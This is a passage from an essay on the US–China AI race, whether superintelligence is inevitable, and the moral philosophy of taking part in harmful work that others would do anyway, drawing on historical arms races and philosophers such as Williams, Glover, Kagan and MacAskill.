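If losing control means that everyone dies, then racing makes sense in the last case only if a Chinese victory would be almost as bad as human extinction. Some people think permanent totalitarian rule would be nearly that bad. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might reason this way, as people did in the Cold War when they said "Better dead than Red". Someone who thinks the risk of losing control is tiny, and that racing wouldn't change it much, will conclude from the same formula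 that racing makes sense.

Aschenbrenner's answer is to use the lead to get safety right. But a country with an eight-month lead can use at most eight months for safety work before its rival catches up, and Amodei thinks developers need an extra year or two. Chip controls might make up some of the difference. The US government would also have to be willing to give up some of its lead, and so far it has mostly tried to protect it. When Trump and Xi agreed on the warning channel, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

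### Races against rivals who were not running

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to get to AGI first. The original Manhattan Project was a race against Germany. The fear that Germany would build a bomb first was reasonable when the project began, because German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. But by 1942 the German army had given up on building a bomb during the war, and by the end of 1944 American investigators in Europe had found documents showing that Germany was nowhere near having one.

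Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. When he learned that there was no German bomb, he asked to leave, and he left Los Alamos at Christmas 1944. Almost all of his colleagues stayed, and in a 1985 essay he recalled that the reason they gave most often was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. He also remembered General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. The United States tested the bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and used it in August against Japan, which was also far from having one.

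The "missile gap" was a different kind of mistake. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence agencies predicted that it might have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed gap in 1960. By September 1961, satellite photographs had persuaded the agencies that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25. The true number was probably about four, and the United States was well ahead. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles anyway, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had built more long-range missiles than the United States.

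Both cases show that a government can be wrong about a rival for years, and that a project can continue after the reason for starting it is gone. Neither shows that China isn't racing. Germany never had a working reactor, but Chinese companies release models that anyone can test, and those models are months behind American ones. Outsiders therefore know far more about China's AI than Americans knew about the German bomb or Soviet missiles, though they know much less about what China's leaders intend than about what its models can do.

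The history of the atomic bomb also suggests that a lead may not last long. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test, with help from spies at Los Alamos. Being the only country with the world's most powerful weapon had given the United States neither world domination nor an agreement to control the weapon.

### Who gains from the argument

American companies often cite competition from China when they oppose a rule. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the US Senate that restricting technology such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for the Trump administration's AI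 plan, and gave it as a reason to relax copyright rules on training data.

Some of them have made money from it more directly. Transformer, citing The New Yorker, reports that Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions in public money to compete. One official later concluded that the warning was "just being used as a sales pitch". Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, cited the threat from China when they pushed for a bigger Pentagon AI budget, and both won lucrative defence contracts during those years. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund shortly after he published his essay.

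Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world, including China, while Anthropic says selling China advanced chips would throw away America's lead. Each view suits the company's business, because China is a customer for Nvidia and a competitor for Anthropic. One of them may well be right, but we can't tell which from their business interests.

Someone could accept everything Bessent says about China and still support a law like SB 1047. A month-long safety test would take a month off an eight-month lead, or less if the company could keep working on its next model during the test. To argue against the bill on these grounds, opponents would have to show that the delay was long enough for China to catch up.

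## Would advanced AI be built anyway?

Altman wrote in 2015 that humanity would almost definitely not stop developing AI, without giving a date. Bessent's 2026 statement that China would not pause was about one country over the next few years. Both predicted that somebody would build advanced AI anyway, but evidence for one prediction may do little to support the other. Brockman believes OpenAI has already reached AGI, so the dispute is now mostly about superintelligence.

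Someone who calls advanced AI inevitable could mean any of these claims:

- Somebody will build it eventually.
- Somebody will build it by a certain date, such as 2035.
- It will take a particular form, such as autonomous agents that can do every job.
- Somebody will build it whatever any one person, company or country does.

Suppose somebody built superintelligence in 2150, in a form nobody has thought of yet, after one powerful government had held it back for a century. The claim that someone would eventually build it would have been right, but the claims about when it would be built, what form it would take and whether a single actor could make a difference would have been wrong.

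Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, objects to sliding from "eventually" to "now". Given enough time, almost anything will happen, including human extinction. Humans may not be the dominant intelligence in a million years, but that is no more a reason to build superintelligence today than the certainty of death is a reason to die today. Borretti suggests replacing "inevitable" with "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years, so that people have to say which prediction they are making. The blogger jodi7768, in *The inevitability fetish*, describes a similar slide from "you can't stop it" to "you should not stop it" and then to "extend it as fast as you can".

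### Inventions that several people made at once

The best evidence that technology follows its own path comes from inventions that several people made at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent in February 1876, a few hours before his competitor Elisha Gray got to the patent office, as (Roughly) Daily (2025) recounts. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions with more than one independent inventor. It argues that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any single person.

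In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further. He thought that all discoveries were in principle multiple, meaning that more than one person would make them independently, and that single discoveries were the exceptions that needed explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives his example of Henry Cavendish, an 18th-century scientist. Many of Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other people later made them again.

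In his 1963 paper, *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools exist and a good number of investigators are concentrating on the problem. Investors and governments strongly influence how many people work on a problem, so even on Merton's account, the timing of a discovery depends partly on their choices.

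The most confident recent version of the argument comes from Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work. *The future of AI is already written* (2025) compares humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. This is a strong form of technological determinism, the theory that technology develops by its own logic and society has little control over its direction.

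Barnett and colleagues point out that Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. They note that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, money, bureaucracies and standing armies.

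This evidence is much stronger support for the claim that a technology will eventually be invented than for any particular date. Writing appeared in Mesoamerica more than 2,000 years after it appeared in Mesopotamia. The peoples of Mesoamerica also put wheels on toys but did not build carts. Long gaps can occur even in modern science. Einstein described the physical principle behind the laser in 1917, but nobody used it to build a working device until the 1950s.

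Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. They deny only that people can give up a very valuable one altogether, so someone who wants to slow AI down for a few years could accept nearly everything in their account of history. Kulveit, an AI researcher, adds that they treat humanity's present inability to coordinate as permanent, although it could improve. Drago objects in *Technocalvinism* that people can still speed up some technologies relative to others, even if they can't control everything. Mechanize also has a business interest in the conclusion, and its essay ends by recruiting software engineers to "help accelerate the inevitable."

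### How often somebody else would have done it

Lists of multiple discoveries show that they happen, but not how common they are. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* looks for evidence that covers whole fields. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that somebody had beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk of being beaten during a whole project was about 2.5%. A study of structural biology, where researchers register nearly every protein model they complete, found that 2.9% of the proteins had been worked out independently by more than one team. The rate among American patents was far lower, about 0.02%.

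Clancy uses these figures to estimate what happens if a researcher drops an idea. If somebody else has a 2–3% chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody does within 20 years is 54–67%. For most discoveries, then, it may be a long time before anyone else makes them. But important problems attract more people. In the structural biology data, the most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If the yearly chance is 10%, the chance that nobody makes the discovery within 20 years falls to 12%.

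Few problems are as widely known to be important as advanced AI is now, so Clancy's evidence supports the claim that somebody else would build it. The claim was weaker when OpenAI started, because many experts doubted that AGI was feasible and few organisations were spending heavily on it. Clancy thinks discoveries are least likely to be made by someone else when their importance is clear only in hindsight. A researcher who showed in 2018 that language models kept improving as they got larger may have changed the date of AGI more than someone who joins a lab of thousands today.

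The form of a technology also seems to be less fixed than its existence. During the First World War, scientists on opposite sides lost most contact with each other, and the subjects of their papers grew further apart every year. In the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed different specialities. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when he learned from a Soviet colleague that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on problems of that kind. Clancy concludes that the main trunk of human knowledge is robust but the positions of its "branches and twigs" are not.

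### Demand, falling costs and fast followers

Something that can do most human work more cheaply than people can will attract enormous investment. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a US Senate hearing in 2023 that he had estimated the value of AGI at $14 quadrillion or more, and called it "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026), a study of the hearings, reports this testimony and notes that Russell did not explain the figure to the senators. But the incentive to build AGI would be strong even if his estimate were a hundred times too high.

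Borretti replies that people would not receive these benefits if they lost control of superintelligence. That is a good reason not to build it, but the argument will deter only investors who believe it.

Barnett and colleagues think demand will also decide the form of AI. A person with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, but a company could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. They conclude that AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that assists them. This is a reasonable argument for automation, but it doesn't show that one system has to do every job, since a cleaning robot doesn't need to be able to write software or design a virus.

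Costs are also falling. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods had been halving the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If that continued for five years, the computing power needed would fall by a factor of about 180. A training run that costs $1 billion today would then cost less than $6 million, even if chips got no cheaper, and more companies could afford to build systems that are now within reach of only the richest.

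Rivals have usually matched a leading model within a year. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Google announced a comparable model, Gemini Ultra, nine months later, and Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus three months after that. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, and DeepSeek released one of similar ability four months later. The gap between the best American and Chinese models is also less than a year, at eight months.

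But followers can learn from the leader, whereas Hall and Héroult invented independently. By releasing o1, OpenAI showed everyone that reasoning models worked and were worth the money. Followers can also hire the leader's staff, read its papers and train on its models' answers. Their speed shows how quickly companies can catch up with a leader, but they might be slower without one to follow.

### A few companies and even fewer suppliers

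Borretti questions whether advanced AI can be inevitable when its development is so centralized. In Borretti's account, only two companies are in effect at the frontier, both in the same city, and they must spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance slightly. The few people who can do the work keep moving between the same employers, and the companies adopt the same methods at about the same time. By comparison, Sweden, Switzerland and Indonesia all once wanted nuclear weapons, and even North Korea built them, but only the United States and China are serious competitors in AI.

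Borretti exaggerates a little, since Google is also at or near the frontier, and a Chinese company eight months behind could take over if the leaders stopped. But the suppliers are even more concentrated than the developers. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips, and Nvidia designs most of the ones used for AI. Three companies make nearly all of the special memory that AI chips use. Few investors can finance spending commitments like Anthropic's $895.4 billion.

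An industry this concentrated is easier to regulate than one anyone can join. The United States has already used these bottlenecks to slow Chinese companies through chip controls, though it has not stopped them. Concentration may not last, because the same falling costs that help followers will eventually let smaller companies do what only the largest can do now. Concentration is therefore good evidence that governments could delay superintelligence, but weaker evidence that they could prevent it forever.

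Concentration also means that developers could all fail for the same reason. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that five developers each independently have a 50% chance of building superintelligence within ten years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 97%, and it falls only to 94% if one of them leaves. If there is also a 30% chance of something that would stop them all, such as a war over Taiwan, an effective international ban or the failure of the method they all use, the chance that someone succeeds is 68% with five developers and 66% with four.

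In both versions, one developer's departure makes little difference. But superintelligence is close to inevitable only if the developers are independent, and they aren't. This matters for the argument that careful people should join in, because in the earlier made-up example, joining lowered the total risk only if the chance of somebody else building advanced AI was above 85%.

### Technologies that people slowed or refused

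People have chosen not to develop some technologies that they could have developed. In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, Sharpe discusses several of them as proof that developing a technology is a choice and not inevitable. How relevant these cases are to AI depends on why people held back.

Human cloning became a serious possibility in 1997, when Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Many countries banned cloning people, and almost everyone found the idea morally repugnant. Sharpe notes that restraint was also easier because humans take so long to grow up. Barnett and colleagues use the same point to argue against treating cloning as a precedent for AI, since a country that cloned its best scientists would wait decades for any advantage. AI gives an advantage within months, and hundreds of millions of people like using it, so it has very little in common with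 cloning.

Heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants inherit, is a less clear-cut case. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The technique risked unintended mutations, and parents who wanted to avoid passing on a disease could usually have their embryos screened instead. AI has similar safety problems, and specialised systems might provide some of the same benefits as superintelligence. But heritable gene editing had no large industry behind it when governments acted. The restraint may also be temporary, since several American start-ups had raised money to work on the technique by 2025.

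Countries gave up biological weapons despite their military value. The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969, and an international ban took effect in 1975. Sharpe thinks the choice was relatively easy because there was no money in these weapons and the major powers had more effective ones. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme, Biopreparat. Compliance is also hard to check for AI, because the same chips and methods can serve harmless or dangerous purposes. Unlike biological weapons, AI can make money, and no other weapon would be an obvious substitute for superintelligence.

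Supersonic airliners failed mainly for economic reasons. The US Congress stopped funding an American one in 1971, and regulators banned supersonic passenger flights over land two years later because of the noise. Concorde, the British and French airliner, flew passengers from 1976 to 2003, but it used so much fuel that few airlines wanted it. Ordinary jets were slower but much cheaper. AI could fail for similar reasons if customers won't pay enough to cover its costs, and OpenAI's operating loss of $12.3 billion in one quarter shows that this is possible. But leading AI companies have falling costs and rapidly growing sales, which Concorde never had.

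Substitutes also matter in the case of nuclear power, which Borretti cites as proof that modern societies can give up something valuable. Borretti calls it effectively illegal everywhere. That is not true worldwide, since France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power and China is building many new reactors. Barnett and colleagues say Americans could give up nuclear power because coal and gas were available for nearly the same price. They argue that the real test is nuclear weapons, which have no substitute, and that many countries built them despite efforts to stop them.

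In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Sweden and Switzerland could have built them and decided not to. Treaties, American promises of protection and controls on enriched uranium all helped limit the spread. The bomb was still invented, so the history supports the claim that somebody will eventually build a weapon of such value. But it counts against the idea that every country able to build one must do so. Access to advanced chips might limit who can build advanced AI, as access to enriched uranium limited who could build bombs.

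Sharpe admits that several of the successful agreements were made between 1963 and 1975, which may have been an unusually good time for them, and that the incentives to build AGI may be much stronger. The precedents support slowing AI down or limiting its form more than they support giving it up for good.

### If one leading developer left

An example helps in assessing the claim that a single company makes no difference. Suppose the leading developer would build superintelligence in 24 months, and its closest follower, six months behind, would build it in 30. The leader decides today to stop. "Delay" means how much later superintelligence arrives than if the leader had continued. The speeds in the table are made up.

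| What happens to the closest follower | Its speed afterwards | When it finishes | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It carries on as before | 100% | Month 30 | 6 months |
| It gets some of the leader's staff, chips and investors | 110% | Month 27.3 | 3.3 months |
| It gets most of them | 125% | Month 24 | None |
| It has no leader to copy or catch up with | 80% | Month 37.5 | 13.5 months |

The simple answer of six months is therefore only a starting point. It would be one month if the closest follower were one month behind, and it could be zero if the company that stopped were not in the lead.

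If the leader stopped, much of its computing power would remain in use, because data centre owners would look for other customers. Some of its investors would probably put their money into competitors, but others might get nervous, particularly if the leader said it was stopping because the technology was too dangerous. AI stocks fell in September 2026 when company leaders merely called for a slowdown.

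The OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023 provides some evidence about how readily employees would move to a competitor. Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's employees, and within days more than 700 of about 770 had threatened to accept. Altman returned, so they stayed, but a competitor could clearly have hired most of a frontier team very quickly. Those employees wanted to continue their work under the same leader. People whose company had just closed its frontier programme on safety grounds might be less willing to join a rival, though many would presumably still want to work on AI.

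The leader could cause a delay of three to 13 months by itself. That delay is comparable to the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

Several developers leaving together could delay advanced AI much more than one leaving alone. Suppose three followers are six, eight and 20 months behind the leader, and each continues at its old speed. If only the leader leaves, the delay is six months. If only the closest follower leaves, there is no delay. If the leader and the two closest followers all leave, the delay is 20 months. Each company could truthfully say that its own departure would change little, so superintelligence may seem close to inevitable to any one company and still depend on what the whole industry does.

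### A prediction that helps to make itself true

Altman's 2015 prediction became more likely to come true partly because he acted on it by helping to found OpenAI. Each new competitor gave everyone else more reason to believe that somebody would build AGI.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the idea that advanced AI will be built anyway to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge. In 1983, Vinge wrote that a technological "singularity", a point beyond which machines would transform human life, was certain to come. Ten years later, he added that superintelligence offered such large advantages that people would do anything to get it first. Fisher and Severini argue instead that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors have come to believe that it is.

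Their paper compares the assumptions of people who expect AI to transform society with those of sceptics. They argue that the two sides disagree mainly about history, especially about whether past trends in technology will continue. One of their examples is the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal production and predicted in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. They plausibly explain how belief creates competition, but they don't measure how much AI investment comes from belief in inevitability and how much from ordinary hopes of profit.

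Talk of inevitability can also help companies raise money. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that companies make the imminence of AGI central to their pitch to investors, and that the idea that another company will build it anyway gives governments an excuse to do nothing. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) cites a 2022 study which found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. The study described a "lock-in" effect, in which a government that has invested in AI has a reason to continue because it needs the investment to pay off.

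Belief can attract people and money, but it can't make a method work. In the 1980s the US government spent $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly from fear that Japan would dominate AI. The AI Now Institute says the initiative failed even by its own standards. The methods behind the current boom do work, so belief can now have a large effect on how soon AI arrives and who builds it.

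Leach's study of the Senate shows in more detail how legislators use the claim. Between 2023 and 2024, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings on the oversight of AI, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then divided what people said into passages of about three lines and grouped these by theme, looking for assumptions about AI that the participants shared.

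Leach found three such assumptions: AI will have tremendous benefits, AI is inevitable, and American companies building AI serve American values. William Dally of Nvidia told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal mentioned that some experts wanted a pause and said, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach points out that a senator who believes this has a reason not to try for a pause. Leach also notices a contradiction in the industry's testimony, since witnesses described AI as unstoppable but also as so fragile that strict rules might hold it back.

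These claims can be consistent if a company believes that AI is inevitable but that strict American rules would affect when it arrives and who builds it. But then the company could no longer argue that regulation would be pointless because AI is inevitable.

The study shows that senators and companies talked about AI in similar ways, but it is weaker evidence that the senators learned to talk this way from the companies. Booker spoke about the genie at the first hearing, before Dally did at the third. Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but the paper lists only eight of the 21 solely in that category and several others as partly or formerly in it. The paper also gives examples of each assumption but doesn't count how often people expressed or disputed it.

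Some people who believed advanced AI was inevitable still proposed rules for it. Altman said at the first hearing that Congress should create an agency to license the most powerful models. In September 2023 Blumenthal and a Republican colleague, Josh Hawley, proposed their own licensing system, which Congress did not enact. A licensing agency could have refused permission for a dangerous model. Blumenthal apparently thought that a pause was unrealistic but that the government could still decide which models companies were allowed to build.

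## If someone else would do it, is it still wrong?

Even if somebody will build superintelligence whether or not a particular person or company takes part, taking part could still be wrong. A contract killer could make the same excuse, since the client can usually hire another one. Philosophers have argued about this excuse since the 1970s, when their usual example was research on chemical weapons.

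### George and the weapons laboratory

In 1973 the British philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist called George who has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept, because he opposes such weapons. The older man doesn't much like them either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on without George. He also knows that if George refuses, the job will go to a man with no such scruples, who would probably push the research along faster. Venkatesh quotes the story in *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons* and uses it to test several moral theories.

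A utilitarian, who judges an act by how much well-being results from it, would say George should take the job. If he accepts, the weapons take longer to develop than if he refuses, and his family has an income. His distaste for the work counts only slightly against accepting.

Williams objected that the utilitarian treats George's opposition to these weapons as just one more feeling to weigh, when it is one of the commitments that make him who he is. He also thought that people are more responsible for what they do themselves than for what they fail to stop others from doing. But he didn't think refusing was always right. In his other example, a traveller called Jim finds soldiers about to shoot 20 prisoners, and their captain offers to free 19 of them if Jim shoots one. Williams thought Jim should probably accept, but he objected that utilitarians made the decision look easy.

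The philosopher Jonathan Glover defended the utilitarian way of deciding in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Glover, 2003, in Polish translation). He thought that someone who keeps his own hands clean while other people suffer for it cares too much about his own virtue. He compared such a person to the old woman in *The Brothers Karamazov* whose guardian angel is pulling her out of a burning lake with an onion. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and the onion breaks. Glover added that we can admire a man who can't bring himself to shoot a prisoner and still think he made the wrong choice.

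His reply is stronger against Jim's refusal than against George's. If Jim refuses, 19 people die whom he could have saved. If George refuses, another chemist takes the job, and the harm depends on how much worse that chemist is. Williams stipulated that the other man was waiting and would be worse. An AI developer who believes the same about its competitors has to estimate how likely they are to take its place and how much worse they would be.

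### Differences too small to notice

People often say an act makes no difference when they mean it makes a small one. Glover thought the difference sometimes only seems small because the problem is so large. A donation that saves one person from starving seems negligible beside a famine that threatens millions, but it matters as much to that person as it would if nobody else were in danger.

In other cases the effect on each person really is tiny. Glover distinguished two kinds of threshold. An election has an absolute threshold, because a vote that doesn't change the winner has no effect on the result. If one candidate gets 1,000 votes, the other loses with 999 and wins with 1,001. A power shortage has a discrimination threshold. Someone who turns on an electric heater may lengthen the power cut for everybody by a hundredth of a second. Nobody will notice that, but every extra heater makes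 the cut a little longer, and eventually people notice.

He showed what happens if we count unnoticeable harms as zero. One hundred hungry, armed bandits raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's plate. The bandits begin to doubt that this is right. Each plate holds 100 beans, and nobody would miss a single bean, so the next week each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers again lose their entire lunch, but the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013).

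Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, which is one lunch, the same as the week before. He called this the principle of divisibility. It applies to an AI company as much as to the village. If 5,000 people build a dangerous system together, the danger remains even though each of them did only a little of the work.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, rejects dividing an outcome into individual shares this way. Suppose five people together save 25 lives when four would have been enough. Each person's share is five lives, although any one of them could have left without anybody dying. A rescuer who believed in shares might stay with the group when she could have saved someone else elsewhere. Glover could reply that he divides harm only where it comes in degrees, not where there is an absolute threshold, but then he needs another answer for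 thresholds.

Kagan's own answer is to multiply the harm by the chance of causing it. A butcher doesn't order a new chicken every time he sells one. He waits until he has sold 25 and then orders another crate of 25. A customer who buys one chicken therefore has a 24 in 25 chance of making no difference and a 1 in 25 chance of causing farmers to raise and kill 25 more. On average, that comes to one chicken for each purchase. If we count a chicken's suffering as 3 and the pleasure of eating it as 1, the sum is:

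(24/25 × 1) + (1/25 × (1 − 75)) = −2

So the customer shouldn't buy the chicken, even though buying it will almost certainly do no harm.

Julia Nefsky, Kagan's best-known critic, doubts that there is always a threshold to cross. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, 10,000 people each have a pint of water to give to 10,000 thirsty men in a desert. Each pint is shared among all the men and gives each of them one extra drop. Nefsky thinks there is no exact number of drops at which a man starts to feel better, so no single pint has even a small chance of being the one that matters. Kagan's side replies that if one more drop never made a difference, then 10,000 drops couldn't either. This is a version of the puzzle about how many grains of sand make a heap. Nefsky answers that everyone has to solve that puzzle, and that it doesn't prove there are hidden thresholds. Gunnemyr (2024),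 in *Making a vague difference*, thinks Nefsky has found serious faults in Kagan's argument but hasn't shown that his conclusion is wrong.

The chance of triggering a harm may also be much smaller than the average suggests. Shops and suppliers keep spare stock, and *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) discusses Mark Budolfson's argument that someone who knew about such buffers could be fairly sure of being far from the trigger. Even a person who does trigger the harm may only make it happen sooner. In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Nefsky describes Budolfson's example of a car journey that pushes the atmosphere past a dangerous level. If the driver had stayed at home, another driver would have done so a fraction of a second later.

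This last objection is weaker for frontier AI than for driving. There are more than a billion cars, but only a few companies could be the first to build superintelligence. If the leader stopped, the delay could be months rather than a fraction of a second.

### When a replacement is waiting

Kagan's method doesn't help with George. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, points out that someone is certain to take George's job, so he doesn't make that any more likely by accepting. If the other chemist would do equivalent work, George's choice makes no expected difference. Venkatesh calls this pre-emption, because George acts before someone else can do the same thing. It can happen even when the act has an enormous effect.

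The zero holds only if the replacement is certain. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that George would do 10 units of harm a year and his rival would do 12. If the chance that the rival takes the job is *p*, refusing leads to 12*p* units of harm a year on average, so accepting reduces the expected harm only if *p* is above about 83%. If the rival is no worse than George, accepting increases the expected harm whenever the rival might not take the job. George's need for a salary might still justify accepting, but it would have to outweigh that added harm. A company that joins the race to build AI reduces expected harm only if it meets the same kind of condition.

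Pre-emption causes more trouble when many people reason the same way. If most of the chemists in the laboratory took their jobs to keep out someone worse, people who all oppose chemical weapons would end up developing them. Venkatesh gives the real example of Chuck Prince, who ran the American bank Citigroup. The bank had avoided complicated investments based on risky mortgages, and its profits fell behind its rivals'. From 2005, Prince rapidly expanded the bank's business in these investments. Had he refused, rivals would have taken more of the market, or Citigroup would have replaced him. He said in 2007 that "as long as the music is playing" you have to dance. The banks' investments then helped cause the financial crisis.

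Venkatesh's solution is that groups have duties, just as individuals do. George ought to take the job, but scientists as a group ought to refuse such work, which in practice means establishing a strong norm against it. This explains why George would feel torn, but Kagan objects that it isn't clear what a person should do when the group's duty conflicts with their own. It is also hard to say what scientists can do as a group if they have no organisation. AI is an easier case, since there are only a few frontier developers and their leaders know one another. A company could be justified in its own decision to continue and still be at fault for not trying to get all of them to stop.

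*When is inefficacy objectionable*, a 2020 essay, is more lenient toward the individual. It argues that if everyone else is determined to cause a harm whatever I do, I achieve nothing by refusing to join in, and the fault is theirs. That seems right if the others really are determined, but an AI company can't assume that its rivals are. They may be continuing only because they expect it to continue, in which case each company is using the others as its excuse. The September 2026 calls for a slowdown suggest that at least some companies might have slowed down if the others had.

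Glover's own answer to the chemist's case relied on side effects. A chemist who refuses the job can look for more useful work. If he takes it, the other candidates will complain about the shortage of jobs, but they won't do anything to discredit weapons research. If he refuses on principle, he may slightly change his colleagues' opinion of weapons research, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. He could take the job and deliberately work slowly, but he would have to deceive his employers for years, and Glover doubted that anyone could make a habit of lying in one part of their life without it spreading to the rest.

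Glover used the word "spirals" for side effects that build on themselves. When people sell a currency, others lose confidence and sell too. A small party that gains votes looks more likely to win, so it gains more. Resignations from an AI lab could spiral too, if each one makes the next easier, and so could a growing belief that everyone talented works at a frontier lab. Nobody can say in advance how many resignations it would take to start a spiral. Glover admitted that side effects won't always be enough to make taking a job wrong. A refusal by someone as famous as the philosopher Bertrand Russell might have had a huge influence, but most scientists are obscure, and one with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the job.

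### Taking a harmful job in order to do good

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) argues for taking a harmful job that someone else would otherwise fill. He imagines Sophie, a graduate who wants to do as much good as she can. If she saves ten lives a week working for a charity, but the next applicant would have saved nine, her taking the job saves only one extra life a week. She could do more good by earning $150,000 a year in another career and giving away $100,000 of it, because whoever would have taken that job instead would probably have given away very little.

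Suppose the well-paid job is at a petrochemical company. MacAskill argues that Sophie harms nobody by taking it, because another engineer would have helped to produce the same emissions, and that her donations make other people better off. He adds that the victims of climate change would ask her to accept if they understood the situation. He compares her to Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran factories for the Nazis less efficiently than another manager would have and used his profits to save 1,200 Jews.

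MacAskill doesn't extend this to working as a hit man or a concentration camp guard, partly because a decent person could hardly do such work and partly because the moral reasons against it are much stronger. He also accepts that George may have good reason to refuse, but thinks many young people have no deep commitment against the careers open to them, or have one they would give up if they thought about it more carefully.

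MacAskill's two examples are hard to reconcile. He assumes that Sophie would be a better charity worker than the person she displaced, because the charity chose her first. But an oil company also tries to choose the best applicant, so she would probably help it produce more oil, unless she held back on purpose. His defence also depends on Sophie donating her salary, so an engineer at an AI lab who keeps hers can't use most of it.

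80,000 Hours, the careers advice organisation that MacAskill co-founded, partly retracted the argument in 2015. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, its staff apologised for sometimes giving a misleadingly simple account of replaceability, which they had used as a partial defence of harmful jobs. They still thought a person's true impact is smaller than it first appears, but usually nobody knows how much smaller. Even if half of a large harm would have happened anyway, the other half is still a large harm. An employer may not find anyone else at the same salary, or the second choice may be much worse at the job. Hiring one person also affects where other people work.

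Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, had already called this last problem the "Iteration Effect". The person who takes the job usually leaves another one, which someone else then has to fill, and so on.

Here is a made-up example of such a chain. Ana, a university researcher, gets an offer from a frontier AI lab, where she would do 100 units of work a year. If she declines, the lab will try to hire Ben, who does 90. Comparing only Ana and Ben suggests that her decision makes a difference of 10 units, but this leaves out the effect on Ben's current employer. He works for a second frontier lab, which would try to replace him with Cara from a third. The third lab would then try to hire Dan, who is new to the industry and does 70. Each lab has a 10% chance of failing to find anyone.

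| If Ana declines | Chance | Work the industry loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The first lab fails to hire Ben or anyone else | 10% | 100 |
| Ben moves, but the second lab can't replace him | 9% | 100 |
| Ben and Cara move, but the third lab can't replace her | 8.1% | 100 |
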